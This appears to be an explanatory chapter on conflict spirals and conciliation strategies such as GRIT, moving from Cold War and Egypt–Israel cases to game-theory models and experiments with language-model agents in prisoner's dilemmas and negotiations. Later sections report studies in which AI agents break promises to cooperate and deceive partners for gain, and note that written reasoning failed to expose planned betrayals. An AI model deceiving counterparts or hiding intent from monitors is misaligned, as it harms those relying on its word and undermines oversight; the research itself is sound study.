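In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, President John F. Kennedy announced at American University that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states refrained. According to the Clinton St. Quarterly, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers five days later, and within ten days of the speech the two governments had agreed on an emergency hotline. In August they signed a treaty banning atmospheric tests, and the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) attributes the treaty to Kennedy's announcement.

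The sociologist Amitai Etzioni studied these months in *The Kennedy Experiment* and found that the thaw stalled by autumn, partly because it had succeeded so well that the Soviets were returning American initiatives and offering their own. Washington had to keep matching them or spoil the new mood. West Germany objected, and an election year was approaching. Osgood's rules deal at length with what to do when an opponent fails to reply, but an initiator may also be unprepared for an eager reply.

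Kennedy was probably not following GRIT. Bidgood counts him among the presidents who used the approach and notes that Kennedy's papers list a copy of Osgood's book that a man in Ann Arbor had sent. But McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said he had not heard of GRIT until many years later and that Kennedy had no initiatives in mind beyond the speech.

The speech may also have been only partly responsible for the easing of tensions. The missile crisis had already given both leaders a strong reason to reduce the danger, and Kennedy announced in the same speech that the two governments and Britain had agreed to hold talks on a test ban. The concessions were also small, since neither side gave up anything that closed off its later options and the treaty let underground testing continue.

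Egypt sacrificed much more when its president, Anwar Sadat, visited Jerusalem. In November 1977 he told the Egyptian parliament that he was willing to go to Israel, which Egypt did not recognise and had fought four years earlier. He addressed the Israeli parliament less than two weeks later, and said that a psychological barrier made up 70 per cent of the problem between the two countries. They signed a peace treaty in 1979, and by 1982 Israel had withdrawn from the Sinai Peninsula. The visit angered other Arab governments, which suspended Egypt from the Arab League after the treaty.

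Psychologists often cite Sadat's 1977 visit to Jerusalem as a success for unilateral conciliation, but it broke Osgood's rule about starting small. Egyptian and Israeli envoys had met secretly in Morocco two months before, so Sadat had some idea of how Israel might respond. The case is better evidence for a single dramatic and politically risky gesture than for a graduated series of concessions.

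Mikhail Gorbachev's policy looks more like GRIT. He suspended Soviet nuclear tests in 1985 and extended the suspension even though the United States kept testing. In December 1988 he announced large cuts in Soviet forces without asking for equal cuts in return. Alan Collins examined these moves in *GRIT, Gorbachev and the end of the Cold War* (1998) and later described them as a "perhaps unconscious" use of a GRIT-type strategy.

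Scholars disagree about what the moves achieved. Rival explanations are that American strength forced the Soviet Union to yield, or that Gorbachev needed to cut military spending to revive the economy. Jason Ralph, in *Security dilemmas and the end of the Cold War* (1999), accepted that GRIT contributed to the end of the military conflict but objected that the Cold War was about more than the military balance. He thought the United States could not respond fully until Gorbachev was secure in office and the Soviet Union had become more liberal. Collins, in *Reply* (1999), answered that Washington had worked with authoritarian governments throughout the Cold War.

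Collins's account of the American response supports GRIT less than his general argument does. Gorbachev's persistence helped to end the confrontation, but Collins found that the Reagan administration seemed intent on "pocketing the concessions", which it attributed to its own tough stance. Osgood's rules are supposed to prevent an opponent from drawing that conclusion. Collins also linked the administration's attitude to a Russian sense of betrayal in the 1990s, when anti-Western politicians could point to concessions that the West had taken for granted.

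Single cases have too many possible explanations, so Goldstein and Freeman, in *Three-Way Street*, analysed relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China over about 40 years. They scored reported events by how friendly or hostile they were and examined the timing of those events, much as in the Granger tests described earlier. They found that the three powers reciprocated, and they saw Gorbachev's policy as a "super-version" of GRIT.

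A rival explanation to reciprocity was bureaucratic routine, in which governments mostly repeat what they did before. Goldstein and Freeman (1991), in *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations*, addressed that dispute and criticised earlier studies for measurement errors and for neglecting China. Goldstein later used the book's results to build a formal model of relations between the United States and China in *Great-Power Cooperation Under Conditions of Limited Reciprocity* (1995). If reciprocity is real but weak, a single small gesture may produce no visible response, which favours Osgood's advice to keep making gestures. But the statistics cover all friendly and hostile acts, most of which were not part of an announced plan, so they support GRIT's assumption that states answer in kind more than they support GRIT itself.

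### Do concessions invite larger demands?

American officials who credited their own toughness for Gorbachev's concessions had a reason to ask for more. Sidney Siegel and Lawrence Fouraker, who studied bargaining between buyers and sellers in the laboratory around 1960, explained this effect by arguing that a bargainer who receives a generous concession raises its aspirations and then concedes less itself. If Bolt hoped to recover half of the withheld payment and Acme releases all of it at once, Bolt may start asking for compensation too.

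Osgood expected the recipient of a concession to reciprocate, while Siegel and Fouraker expected the recipient to demand more. Either can happen, depending on why the recipient thinks the concession was made. A recipient who attributes it to pressure has reason to press harder. GRIT's announcements are meant to present the concession as part of a plan for ending the conflict, and a recipient who believes this learns nothing about whether pressure works. Keeping the first steps small also limits how much they raise the recipient's hopes.

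Deterrence theorists have a broader objection. Pool (1961), in *On Escalation and Deterrence*, denied that wars grow mainly because each side angers the other. He argued that a side escalates when the current limits on fighting put it at a disadvantage and it expects to do better by breaking them, and that it stops when another step would leave it worse off. He claimed that the United States refrained from bombing Chinese airfields during the Korean War because it expected the Soviet Union to make a rational military reply. On this view, soothing words will not restrain a calculating opponent, and weakness at any level of force gives that opponent a reason to move the fight there.

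This is a strong argument against unilateral disarmament, but GRIT requires the initiator to keep enough force to make escalation unprofitable. Pool also allowed for concessions. He noted that the winning side may have to offer "generous incentives" to the side losing under the current limits, since the losing side decides whether to keep them.

Fear of looking weak also discourages people from making the first move. *Don't Look Back in Anger* points out that when each side blames the other for starting the conflict, compromise feels like giving in to a bully, and both believe they are owed an apology. Whoever moves first needs to know which concessions are likely to change a suspicious opponent's mind.

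### Kydd's reassurance model

In the political scientist Andrew Kydd's model (*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, 2000), a concession is convincing if a trustworthy party would risk making it and an untrustworthy one would not. The untrustworthy party has more to lose by cooperating, because it gives up a chance to exploit the other side.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested a version of the model with real money. There are two types of player, and each knows only its own type. A well-meaning player prefers mutual cooperation to taking advantage of the other, while an exploiter prefers the reverse. Counted in thirds of a dollar, the payoffs are:

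| What happens | Well-meaning player gets | Exploiter gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 2 |
| This player defects, the other cooperates | 2 | 3 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 |
| This player cooperates, the other defects | 0 | 0 |

The game has two rounds, and the players choose at the same time in each. The first-round payoffs are multiplied by a number α, so if α is 0.4, the first round is worth 40 per cent as much as the second. Trust, written t, is the probability that the other player is well-meaning.

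Suppose well-meaning players cooperate in the first round and exploiters defect. Everyone can then tell the types apart, and in the second round well-meaning players cooperate only with those who cooperated in the first. This arrangement lasts only if neither type wants to depart from it.

An exploiter could fake goodwill by cooperating in the first round. It would score α less in that round whichever type it meets, since it gets 2α instead of 3α from a well-meaning player and 0 instead of α from another exploiter. But it can then cheat a well-meaning player in the second round, for 3 points instead of 1. This raises its expected second-round score by 2t, so **an exploiter gains nothing overall by faking when α is at least 2t**.

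A well-meaning player who cooperates first gains α if the other player is also well-meaning and loses α if the other is an exploiter, so the expected loss is α(1 − 2t). Cooperating first also lets two well-meaning players cooperate in the second round, where each earns 3 points instead of 1. The expected gain from this is 2t, so **cooperating first is worthwhile when α(1 − 2t) is at most 2t**.

With trust at one third, the gain is 0.67 for both types, and the results at three levels of stakes are:

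| First-round stakes (α) | Exploiter's cost of faking | Does it fake? | Well-meaning player's expected cost | Does it cooperate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.40 | Yes | 0.13 | Yes |
| 1 | 1.00 | No | 0.33 | Yes |
| 3 | 3.00 | No | 1.00 | No |

When the stakes are 0.4, cooperation is weak evidence that a player means well, because exploiters would cooperate too. When the stakes are 3, even well-meaning players are too afraid to cooperate. When the stakes are 1, only well-meaning players cooperate, so a player's first move shows whether they mean well.

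Kydd concluded that well-meaning parties can always find a suitable first step, however little they trust each other. The formulas agree, but they also show that the right step becomes harder to find:

| Trust (t) | Smallest convincing stakes | Largest stakes a well-meaning player will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 1/4 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1/5 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 1/10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

When trust is one third, an initiator can misjudge the stakes by a wide margin and still succeed, but when trust is one tenth, the stakes must fall between 0.20 and 0.25. In a bitter conflict, an initiator with only a rough idea of the other side's suspicions will probably choose a step that is either unconvincing or too frightening.

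The model supports Osgood's advice to start small and take larger steps as trust grows. It conflicts with his wish to make each step safe, because if a well-meaning initiator can take a step without losing anything, an exploiter may lose very little by taking it too. By this standard, Kennedy's suspension of atmospheric tests was weak evidence of his intentions, and Sadat's trip was strong evidence. The initiator therefore needs steps that would hurt it, but that it could survive, if the opponent took advantage of them.

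It also explains an objection by the political scientist Nicholas Wheeler, whom Bidgood cites, that nothing in GRIT guarantees that a party who has behaved well so far will do so when the stakes are higher. If the early steps were too small to be worth exploiting, an exploiter would also reciprocate them all and wait for a larger one.

Retaliation can make cooperation less informative too. *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* models a tension between getting the other side to cooperate now and learning whether to trust it later. A party that expects prompt punishment for defecting has a reason to cooperate whatever its aims. Acme might get its shipments back by threatening to cancel orders, but it would not learn whether Bolt would keep delivering without the threat.

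Kydd's model does not fully answer the aspiration objection. Its players consider whether a concession is a trick, but not whether the person making it will give way under pressure. The Reagan administration read Gorbachev's concessions as a sign that he would. A concession that requires a real sacrifice can make the problem worse, since a desperate party might also accept the sacrifice. Osgood's rules on retaliation have to address this by showing that pressure brings an equal response and not another concession.

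### How people respond to costly concessions

Yoder and Haynes ran their experiment with 321 people, nearly all undergraduates. They used a computer to pair participants at random for each game, told each player their own type, and set trust at one third, one half or two thirds. They also varied the first-round stakes from 0.2 to 2.

The results went in the direction Kydd's mechanism predicts. Well-meaning players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 per cent at the highest. Players who saw a cooperative first move also raised their trust more at the highest stakes than at the lowest. Well-meaning pairs cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate.

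They still cooperated much less than the model predicts. At the lowest level of trust, between 60 and 80 per cent of well-meaning pairs failed to cooperate in the second round, even at intermediate stakes. Well-meaning players were also less willing to make the first cooperative move when trust was low. These pairs had no real conflict of interest and no history of injury, so their failure to cooperate is a reason for caution about relying on a single costly gesture. However, GRIT allows for many gestures, with explanations, whereas Yoder and Haynes's players had one chance and could not talk.

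The effect of a conciliatory signal also depends on who receives it. *Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2020) reports two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Costly signals of reassurance had the most effect on the people who needed reassurance least, so opinions moved further apart. An initiator that judges its progress by the most favorable replies could therefore make riskier concessions while the people most hostile to it remain unconvinced.

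## Language model agents in repeated prisoner's dilemmas

In an early experiment on forgiveness in language models, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023, *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*) had GPT-4 play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against a simple program that defected in the first round and cooperated from then on. After the first-round defection, GPT-4 never cooperated again. Renaming the options, reordering them or paying in dollars instead of points made no difference.

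GPT-4 resumed cooperating in round 3 when the experimenters added a sentence to its instructions saying that the other player sometimes made mistakes. So it could forgive a defection, but only after someone suggested that it might be an error. The original result is also hard to interpret because GPT-4 knew when the game would end, so it may have been exploiting its partner rather than holding a grudge. Defecting in every round earns the most points against a partner that cooperates whatever happens, and GPT-4 did that when the experimenters told it in advance how its partner, a program, would behave.

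Other models of the period were more cooperative. In *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), Fontana, Pierri and Aiello tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 against opponents that cooperated at random, some rarely and some nearly always. All three models tended to cooperate more than people do. Yet Llama 3's play resembled "grim trigger", a rule that cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for good. A model can therefore cooperate often on average and still not resume cooperating after an opponent defects.

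Comparisons with people suggest that models adjust less to their circumstances. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated in 56.1 per cent of rounds with a fixed partner and 28.5 per cent when partners kept changing, while several models kept cooperating in both conditions. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) found that models share some human rules of thumb, such as cooperating more when another round is likely, but apply them more rigidly. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) describes models as generous and quick to retaliate in matches against 240 classical strategies. Its comparison with people is weak because it used ten participants and its statements about who adapted faster are contradictory.

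Games like these can test three of the five predictions about conflict spirals: that agents respond to hostility with hostility, that a conflict outlasts its cause, and that a conciliatory move can end it. They cannot show whether tactics grow harsher, and only the models' written reasoning is evidence of whether the models see a defection as intended harm.

### How often different models forgive

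In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) compared how forgiving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were. In the last of their seven tournaments, small models from the three companies played one another, a random player and a program that tried to infer its opponent's strategy. The payoffs were the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each match had a 10 per cent chance of ending after every round. The first column of figures below shows how often a model cooperated again after cooperating while its opponent defected.

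| Model | Cooperates after being exploited | Cooperates after mutual defection | What a constant defector would earn per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 62.6% | 39.7% | 3.06 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.3% | 16.3% | 1.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.1% | 15.1% | 1.57 |

The last column follows from the other two if the match is long and the rates stay fixed. An opponent that cooperated would earn about 3 points a round. Constant defection would earn slightly more than that against Claude 3 Haiku, which forgave too often to discourage it, and less against the other two models. But the models read the history of the match and might stop forgiving after a long run of defections.

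How often a model forgave depended on its opponents. In an earlier tournament with the same chance of ending, where most opponents were classic strategies, GPT-4o mini went back to cooperating after only 15.5 per cent of the times it was exploited, and Gemini after 3.4 per cent. The later figures are also based on fewer defections, because all three models cooperated in at least 92 per cent of their moves.

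When Payne and Alloui-Cros raised the chance of a match ending after each round to 75 per cent, Gemini's cooperation rate fell to 2.2 per cent and GPT-4o mini's rose to 95.7 per cent. Even a little forgiveness is unsafe when another round is that unlikely, and GPT-4o mini disappeared from the tournament's population.

Newer models cooperate less often than older ones after an opponent defects. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports how often each model cooperated after the opponent cooperated and after the opponent defected. The difference between the two rates is the measure of response pattern introduced earlier.

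| Model | After cooperation | After defection | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 88.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 83.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | 70.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1.1 |

GPT-5 Nano defects almost always, whatever its opponent does, so a conciliatory move would not change its behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 plays close to tit-for-tat. It rarely defects against a peaceful partner but returns nearly every defection, as the first prediction describes.

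The paper argues that a forgiveness rate of 4 to 9 per cent, typical of Anthropic's models, prevents one defection from locking two agents into permanent conflict. But escape would be slow. If two copies of Claude Opus 4.6 kept to the rates in the table, a run of mutual defection would last about 11 rounds before either cooperated, compared with about 167 for two copies of Gemini 3 Flash. Even then, the other copy would probably defect in the same round, and the two would start taking turns punishing each other. Over a very long game, the two copies of Claude would cooperate in about 38 per cent of rounds, because each defects after 7.2 per cent of cooperative moves and forgives 4.5 per cent of defections. Real agents look further back than the last move, so their games may go better or worse.

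### How one probe ended cooperation

The Columbia University study *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) follows such a conflict from its first move. Copies of Gemma-3-12B, a small open model from Google, played each other for 30 rounds under the usual payoffs. They did not know how long the game would last, and their instructions gave a 70 per cent chance of another round. Each move had a 10 per cent chance of being reversed. The instructions included a warning that players might occasionally make unintended moves.

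Every agent also had a private persona, a short description of its character. The neutral persona gave the agent no motive beyond its own payoff. A benevolent agent cared equally about both players' payoffs but would defend itself, and a deceptive agent could mislead its opponent if that served its interest. For each pairing of personas, the researchers ran 15 games without messages and 15 in which the agents could exchange them.

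In one silent game, two neutral agents cooperated for the first few rounds. In round 6, one defected to "probe the opponent's strategy", which its reasoning called a "calculated risk". The other agent retaliated, but by then the first had gone back to cooperating. After that, each agent copied the other's previous move, so whenever one cooperated, the other defected. Two tit-for-tat players fall into the same pattern after one defects by mistake, but here the first defection was a deliberate test.

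Unlike strict tit-for-tat players, the Gemma agents also predicted each other's behavior. By round 20, each had concluded that its opponent was "unlikely to return to a cooperative strategy", and both defected in every remaining round.

The conflict had outlasted its cause, consistent with the fourth prediction. The agents' reasoning supports the third prediction less strongly. Each agent came to see the other's retaliation as a fixed policy and missed its own part in provoking it, but expecting an opponent to defect is not the same as believing that it intends harm. The random errors may have helped push the pair into mutual defection, and the researchers chose this game as an illustration.

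Their figures for all the games show the same harshness. They compared the neutral agents' intended moves with a library of known strategies. When the agents played in silence, the closest matches were unforgiving variants of tit-for-tat, including one that answers a single defection with two. Neutral agents that had fallen into mutual defection returned to cooperation with a probability of only 0.09 per round.

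### What messages and concessions changed

In the games with messages, each agent could send one sentence after choosing its move, and the other agent read it before choosing its next move. Sending a message did not affect the payoffs, and agents did not have to do what they wrote.

Two neutral agents in one of these games both defected in rounds 16 and 17. One wrote that it was defecting this time but added, "I hope we can both cooperate moving forward". Both cooperated in round 18 and mostly kept cooperating until the end.

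Across the neutral agents' games, messages raised an agent's probability of returning to cooperation after mutual defection from 0.09 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.14) to 0.22 (0.18 to 0.27). An agent that returns alone usually gets exploited, so it helps if both return in the same round. If two agents decided independently, this would happen about once in 123 rounds of mutual defection without messages, and about once in 21 with them. Messages could shorten the wait further by letting the agents agree on when to return, as the pair in the example did.

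This partly supports the fifth prediction. The message in round 17 resembles the announcement in Osgood's GRIT strategy, but the agent that sent it was still defecting at the time and gave up nothing. No agent followed a plan of announced steps or kept cooperating while it waited for a reply.

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) tests an actual concession more directly. Two sellers repeatedly choose how much to produce, and both profit most if each produces 3.75 units. In round 6 the experimenters raised one seller's output to 5.625 units, and the other seller, a language model agent, retaliated by producing 5. In the next round they cut the first seller's output to 2.5 units, well below its fair share, and the agent returned to 3.75.

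The agent retaliated with less than it had received, so in Richardson's terms a conflict between two such agents would fade. But the concession came only one round after the betrayal, so the episode cannot show whether the same concession would work after a long conflict.

### Broken promises

In the Columbia study's two-player games, agents could send messages, and those with the deceptive persona broke 84 per cent of their promises to cooperate. Neutral agents broke about 1 per cent and benevolent agents none.

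The deceivers gained little from deception. Against a benevolent partner, a deceiver averaged 1.63 points a round and its partner 1.68. Against a neutral partner, a deceiver averaged 1.69 and its partner 1.55, but two neutral agents playing each other averaged 2.33. Deceivers scored lowest against each other, averaging 1.45. Tirapongprasert and colleagues do not state whether these averages come from the games with messages.

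They also simulated populations in which the personas that earn more become more common. Without messages, a population of deceivers persisted in 26 per cent of the simulations. With messages, deceivers died out. Their promises barely predicted what they would do next, and once a partner stopped cooperating, they had nothing left to exploit.

A classifier trained on the private text that deceptive agents wrote before moving did no better than chance at telling a planned betrayal from a sincere promise that a random error had reversed. A second classifier, which used the model's internal activations, separated the two perfectly, although only 25 of the 1,261 promises were sincere. Tests that look for hostile intent in an agent's written reasoning, as a test of the third prediction would, may therefore miss it.

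Some models break their word even without a deceptive persona. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six games and told them only to get the best outcome for themselves. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the group and then chose its real move. In a game where players could contribute tokens to a shared pool or keep them, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 broke nearly all of their promises in the first round but fewer than one in ten by the last rounds. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick broke between 83 and 91 per cent throughout.

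Unlike the Gemma agents, these models often wrote in their private plans that they would break their promises. Where promise-breaking was most common, the plan described the deviation beforehand in more than 90 per cent of cases. The difference may come from the instructions, because Shi and colleagues asked each agent to plan its announcement as well as its move.

Breaking a promise does not always hurt anyone. In a game where five diners split a restaurant bill equally, Llama agents playing among themselves kept announcing that they would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, which left all of them better off. Llama did badly when it played with other models. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents averaged 0.02 points a round, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. The Llama agent ordered the cheap meal when the others announced that they would, but they ordered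 the expensive one anyway. Letting Llama announce last, after seeing the other announcements, made its result slightly worse.

Honesty does not guarantee cooperation either. In a repeated dining game, Claude and GPT-5.2 agents began by promising to order cheap meals and then ordering expensive ones. By the fourth round, they truthfully announced that they would order the expensive meal and rated each other as trustworthy, but they still earned 2 points each instead of the 3 they would have earned if both had ordered cheap meals.

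For an agent following GRIT, these results make Osgood's third and fifth rules more important. Some counterparts will ignore an announcement until the promised act follows, and others will believe announcements that nobody means to honour. A conciliatory agent has to judge its counterpart by acts it can check.

### Why deception pays in a group

The Columbia study also tested its Gemma agents on a public goods problem, in which everyone shares a benefit whether or not they help provide it. Four agents shared a supply of apples. In each round, each agent either harvested, splitting the available apples equally with the other harvesters, or cleaned up pollution and got nothing. Pollution rose by 8 units a round and each cleaner removed 4, so two agents had to clean in every round to keep it steady. Above a certain level of pollution, the supply of apples shrank.

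The table shows average points per round when one agent had the deceptive persona.

| Partners of the deceiver | Deceiver, in silence | Each partner, in silence | Deceiver, with messages | Each partner, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three benevolent agents | 3.76 | 2.14 | 7.13 | 1.38 |
| Three neutral agents | 3.92 | 2.03 | 7.87 | 1.21 |

Messages raised the total for the group with benevolent partners from 10.18 to 11.27 points a round. The deceiver took more than the whole gain, so the three partners' combined income fell from 6.42 to 4.14. Deceivers had pledged to clean in 43 per cent of the rounds in which they harvested. Their partners responded by cleaning more often than they did without messages.

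The same kind of lie failed in the two-player game because a player can withhold cooperation from the partner who lied. If Bolt's agent breaks a promise, Acme's agent can stop ordering from Bolt, and no other supplier suffers. The apple growers could not withhold cooperation from the deceiver alone. Suppose 12 apples grow in each round and the deceiver never cleans. Two of its three partners must clean, so the deceiver and the third partner get 6 apples each. If the partners take turns, each averages 2 apples a round, while the deceiver gets 6. A partner who harvests in protest instead of cleaning cuts the deceiver's share for a while, but pollution then builds up and the honest agents lose their apples too.

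Every agent could see who had harvested and who had cleaned, but the partners had no way to act on that information, such as excluding a persistent harvester from the next harvest. Agents that share a server or a budget could be in the same position. A conciliatory strategy that relies on proportionate retaliation will protect them poorly unless someone gives them a way to retaliate against a specific agent.

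### Identical agents that defect together

A high rate of defection can also arise without retaliation. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma with messages in which the agents all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same moment, which ruined their scores. Copies of one model with similar instructions and histories tend to make the same choice, so when one defects, the others tend to defect at the same time.

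Anthropic gives no figures for this experiment, but it helps in interpreting the others. When two copies defect for the first time in the same round, neither is retaliating, although a simple count of defections would suggest that they are. The joint defection in rounds 16 and 17 of the Gemma game may have started this way. Scripted moves, like the betrayal and concession in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, avoid this ambiguity.

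Most of the experiments on retaliation pair a model with itself, so their results may not apply to Acme and Bolt, which may well buy their agents from different companies. The Llama agent's losses among Claude agents show that a mixed group can behave very differently.

### How far wording shifts cooperation

All of these rates depend on the text that sets up the game, and sometimes on its layout. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents the same persona, a strategic player trying to earn as much as possible, in different formats. Two GPT-5.2 agents cooperated in 98.2 per cent of rounds when the persona was a plain paragraph and in 23.0 per cent when it was a descriptive list.

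The audit covered four models and two other features of the instructions: how they framed the game and how they presented the record of past rounds. The table gives the largest change, in percentage points, that each feature produced in cooperation between two agents of the same model.

| Model | Format of the persona | Framing of the game | Format of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.2 | 19.3 | 6.2 |
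| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.7 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.7 | 8.8 | 1.0 |

The format of the record had a statistically clear effect only on GPT-5.2. An earlier version of the audit, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), found that describing the game in moral terms tended to raise cooperation.

In three of the four models, the persona's format affected cooperation more when agents played each other than when they played fixed strategies. Switching the persona from a paragraph to a list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 percentage points against four fixed strategies, but by 75 points when two GPT-5.2 agents played each other. Reciprocity could explain the difference. If the list makes each agent slightly more likely to defect, each also faces more defections and defects in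 response. Pairs of DeepSeek-V3.2 agents, however, were less sensitive to the format than single agents playing fixed strategies.

Other features of the set-up also matter. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates that describing a game as sharing between friends rather than as business raises cooperation by about 31 percentage points, even with the same payoffs. It reconstructed the underlying rates from published results and ran no new games. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) had models play in English and Vietnamese and found that the language sometimes mattered as much as the choice of model. Multiplying every payoff by the same number also changed cooperation, although it doesn't change the strategic problem.

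The Columbia study's probabilities of 0.09 and 0.22 therefore describe one small model under one set of instructions. The comparison between them is more reliable than either number, because the silent games and the games with messages used nearly the same text. But nobody has shown that messages help as much when the persona is in another format or when the agents run on a larger model. Anyone who deploys such agents faces the same uncertainty. If Acme tests its purchasing agent thoroughly and later reformats the instructions as a list, it may deploy a much more hostile agent without changing what the instructions ask for.

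## Language model agents in negotiations and disputes

In a written negotiation, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can threaten, accuse, apologise, raise its demand or leave, so its tactics can grow harsher over time. The results depend partly on whether the two sides are making a deal or settling a dispute.

### Deals and disputes

People making a deal hope to start a new relationship, and if the talks fail, they can look for another partner, as a car buyer who can't agree on a price can go to another dealer. People in a dispute already have a relationship, and it has gone wrong. Acme and Bolt made a deal when they signed their supply contract. They are now in a dispute over the withheld payment, and finding another company would not settle it.

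Rakshit, Hale and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution*, draw this distinction and note that anger tends to bring compromise in a deal but retaliation in a dispute. Disputes also end without agreement more often. This happened in 19 per cent of the 2,025 disputes in KODIS, a collection of written role-plays between people, but in only 3 per cent of the negotiations in a similar collection about making deals.

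Every KODIS pair role-plays the same dispute. The buyer paid $75 for what they thought was a Kobe Bryant jersey to give a sick nephew, but the wrong jersey arrived. The seller believes the listing never promised a Bryant jersey. Each has already posted a review accusing the other of deception. They negotiate over the refund, the reviews and any apologies, and either can walk away.

One of these conversations began with a request for a refund and an offer of a partial refund of $50. The seller accused the buyer of lying and threatened to change the bad review. The buyer threatened to publish a screenshot of the listing, the seller threatened to report the buyer for fraud, and the buyer threatened to go to the Attorney General. The seller then walked away. The two people had gone from a request to threats of official action in ten messages, as Pruitt's sequence of tactics would predict.

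### Interests, rights and power

Researchers measure exchanges like this by sorting messages according to the kind of appeal they contain. William Ury, Jeanne Brett and Stephen Goldberg set out three basic categories in 1988: interests (what each side needs), rights (what rules or fairness require) and power (what one side can do to the other). The studies of language models use a longer list, shown here with invented messages from Bolt's agent.

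| Group | Kind of message | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Interests | "We need the money this month to pay our staff." |
| Cooperative | Proposal | "Pay half now and half after the next delivery." |
| Cooperative | Concession | "All right, we'll accept a smaller penalty." |
| Cooperative | Positive expectations | "We both want this contract to last." |
| Neutral | Facts or procedure | "The shipment arrived on Tuesday." |
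| Competitive | Rights | "The contract doesn't allow you to withhold payment." |
| Competitive | Power | "Pay today or we stop deliveries." |

An appeal to rights counts as competitive even when it is polite and correct. Apologies and thanks usually go into a leftover category, so the coding can miss some conciliatory messages.

Brett, Shapiro and Lytle (1998), in *Breaking the Bonds of Reciprocity in Negotiation*, found that outcomes were more one-sided when negotiators answered more of each other's contentious messages in kind. A spiral can therefore do damage even if it ends in an agreement. They also tested three strategies for breaking spirals and found that negotiators can stop a spiral by changing how they communicate. Lytle, Brett and Shapiro (1999), in *Strategic Use of Interests, Rights, and Power to Resolve Disputes*, gave practical advice on when to appeal to interests, rights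 or power.

The KODIS disputes show a similar pattern in people's anger. Rakshit and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the emotions in each message, and its anger ratings correlated at 0.54 with the frustration participants reported. Buyers began angrier than sellers whether or not the pair later settled. In disputes that ended in an impasse, sellers answered with anger and both sides grew angrier, while in those that ended in agreement, sellers stayed calm and the buyers' anger faded. Sellers who reached agreement also showed more compassion at the start, and buyers returned it.

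This fits the first prediction about conflict spirals, that each side returns the other's hostility. It also fits the result from Richardson's equations that one restrained party can end a spiral. But nobody told the sellers how to respond, so some may have been angry because they had already decided not to settle.

### Anger without impasse

Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*, had language models act out the jersey dispute. They ran 250 conversations with each of four models, pairing each model with itself, and compared them with 248 conversations between people. They gave every agent a personality described by 15 adjectives, and the mix of personalities matched that of the human participants.

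A program scored the anger in each message from 0 to 1. The table shows the average over a conversation. Each model's figure is the human average plus the reported gap.

| | Average anger | Conversations that ended in a walk-away | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.29 | 13% | 5.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.47 | 22% | 6.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.47 | 18% | 8.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.50 | 53% | 11.6 |
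| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.65 | 0% | 7.3 |

All four models expressed more anger than people did. Claude expressed the most but never walked away, while Gemini expressed only slightly more than the GPT models and walked away from more than half of its disputes. A model's average anger was therefore a poor predictor of whether it would settle.

These averages measure the level of hostility, not how each speaker responds to the other, so they cannot show a spiral. Kwon and colleagues also compared how anger rose and fell in the models' conversations and in people's, but anger can follow similar curves in two conversations even if the speakers in each are not reacting to one another.

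A sample conversation between two Claude agents shows why the distinction is hard to draw from anger scores. The first four messages scored about 0.9. The buyer's next message, which suggested that both remove their reviews, scored 0.30, and the seller's reply scored 0.15. When the buyer insisted on an apology, the scores rose to between 0.83 and 0.96 for three messages, before the two calmed down and settled. Seven of the ten replies scored within 0.15 of the message before, as they would if the agents were matching each other's anger.

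But the anger scores also depended on what a message was about. The message that scored 0.96 said that the seller might consider apologising, but it also quoted the buyer's review, which had called the seller a liar and a crook. The program may have counted the quoted insult as new anger. If models restate their grievances more often than people do, this could account for some of the extra anger measured in their messages.

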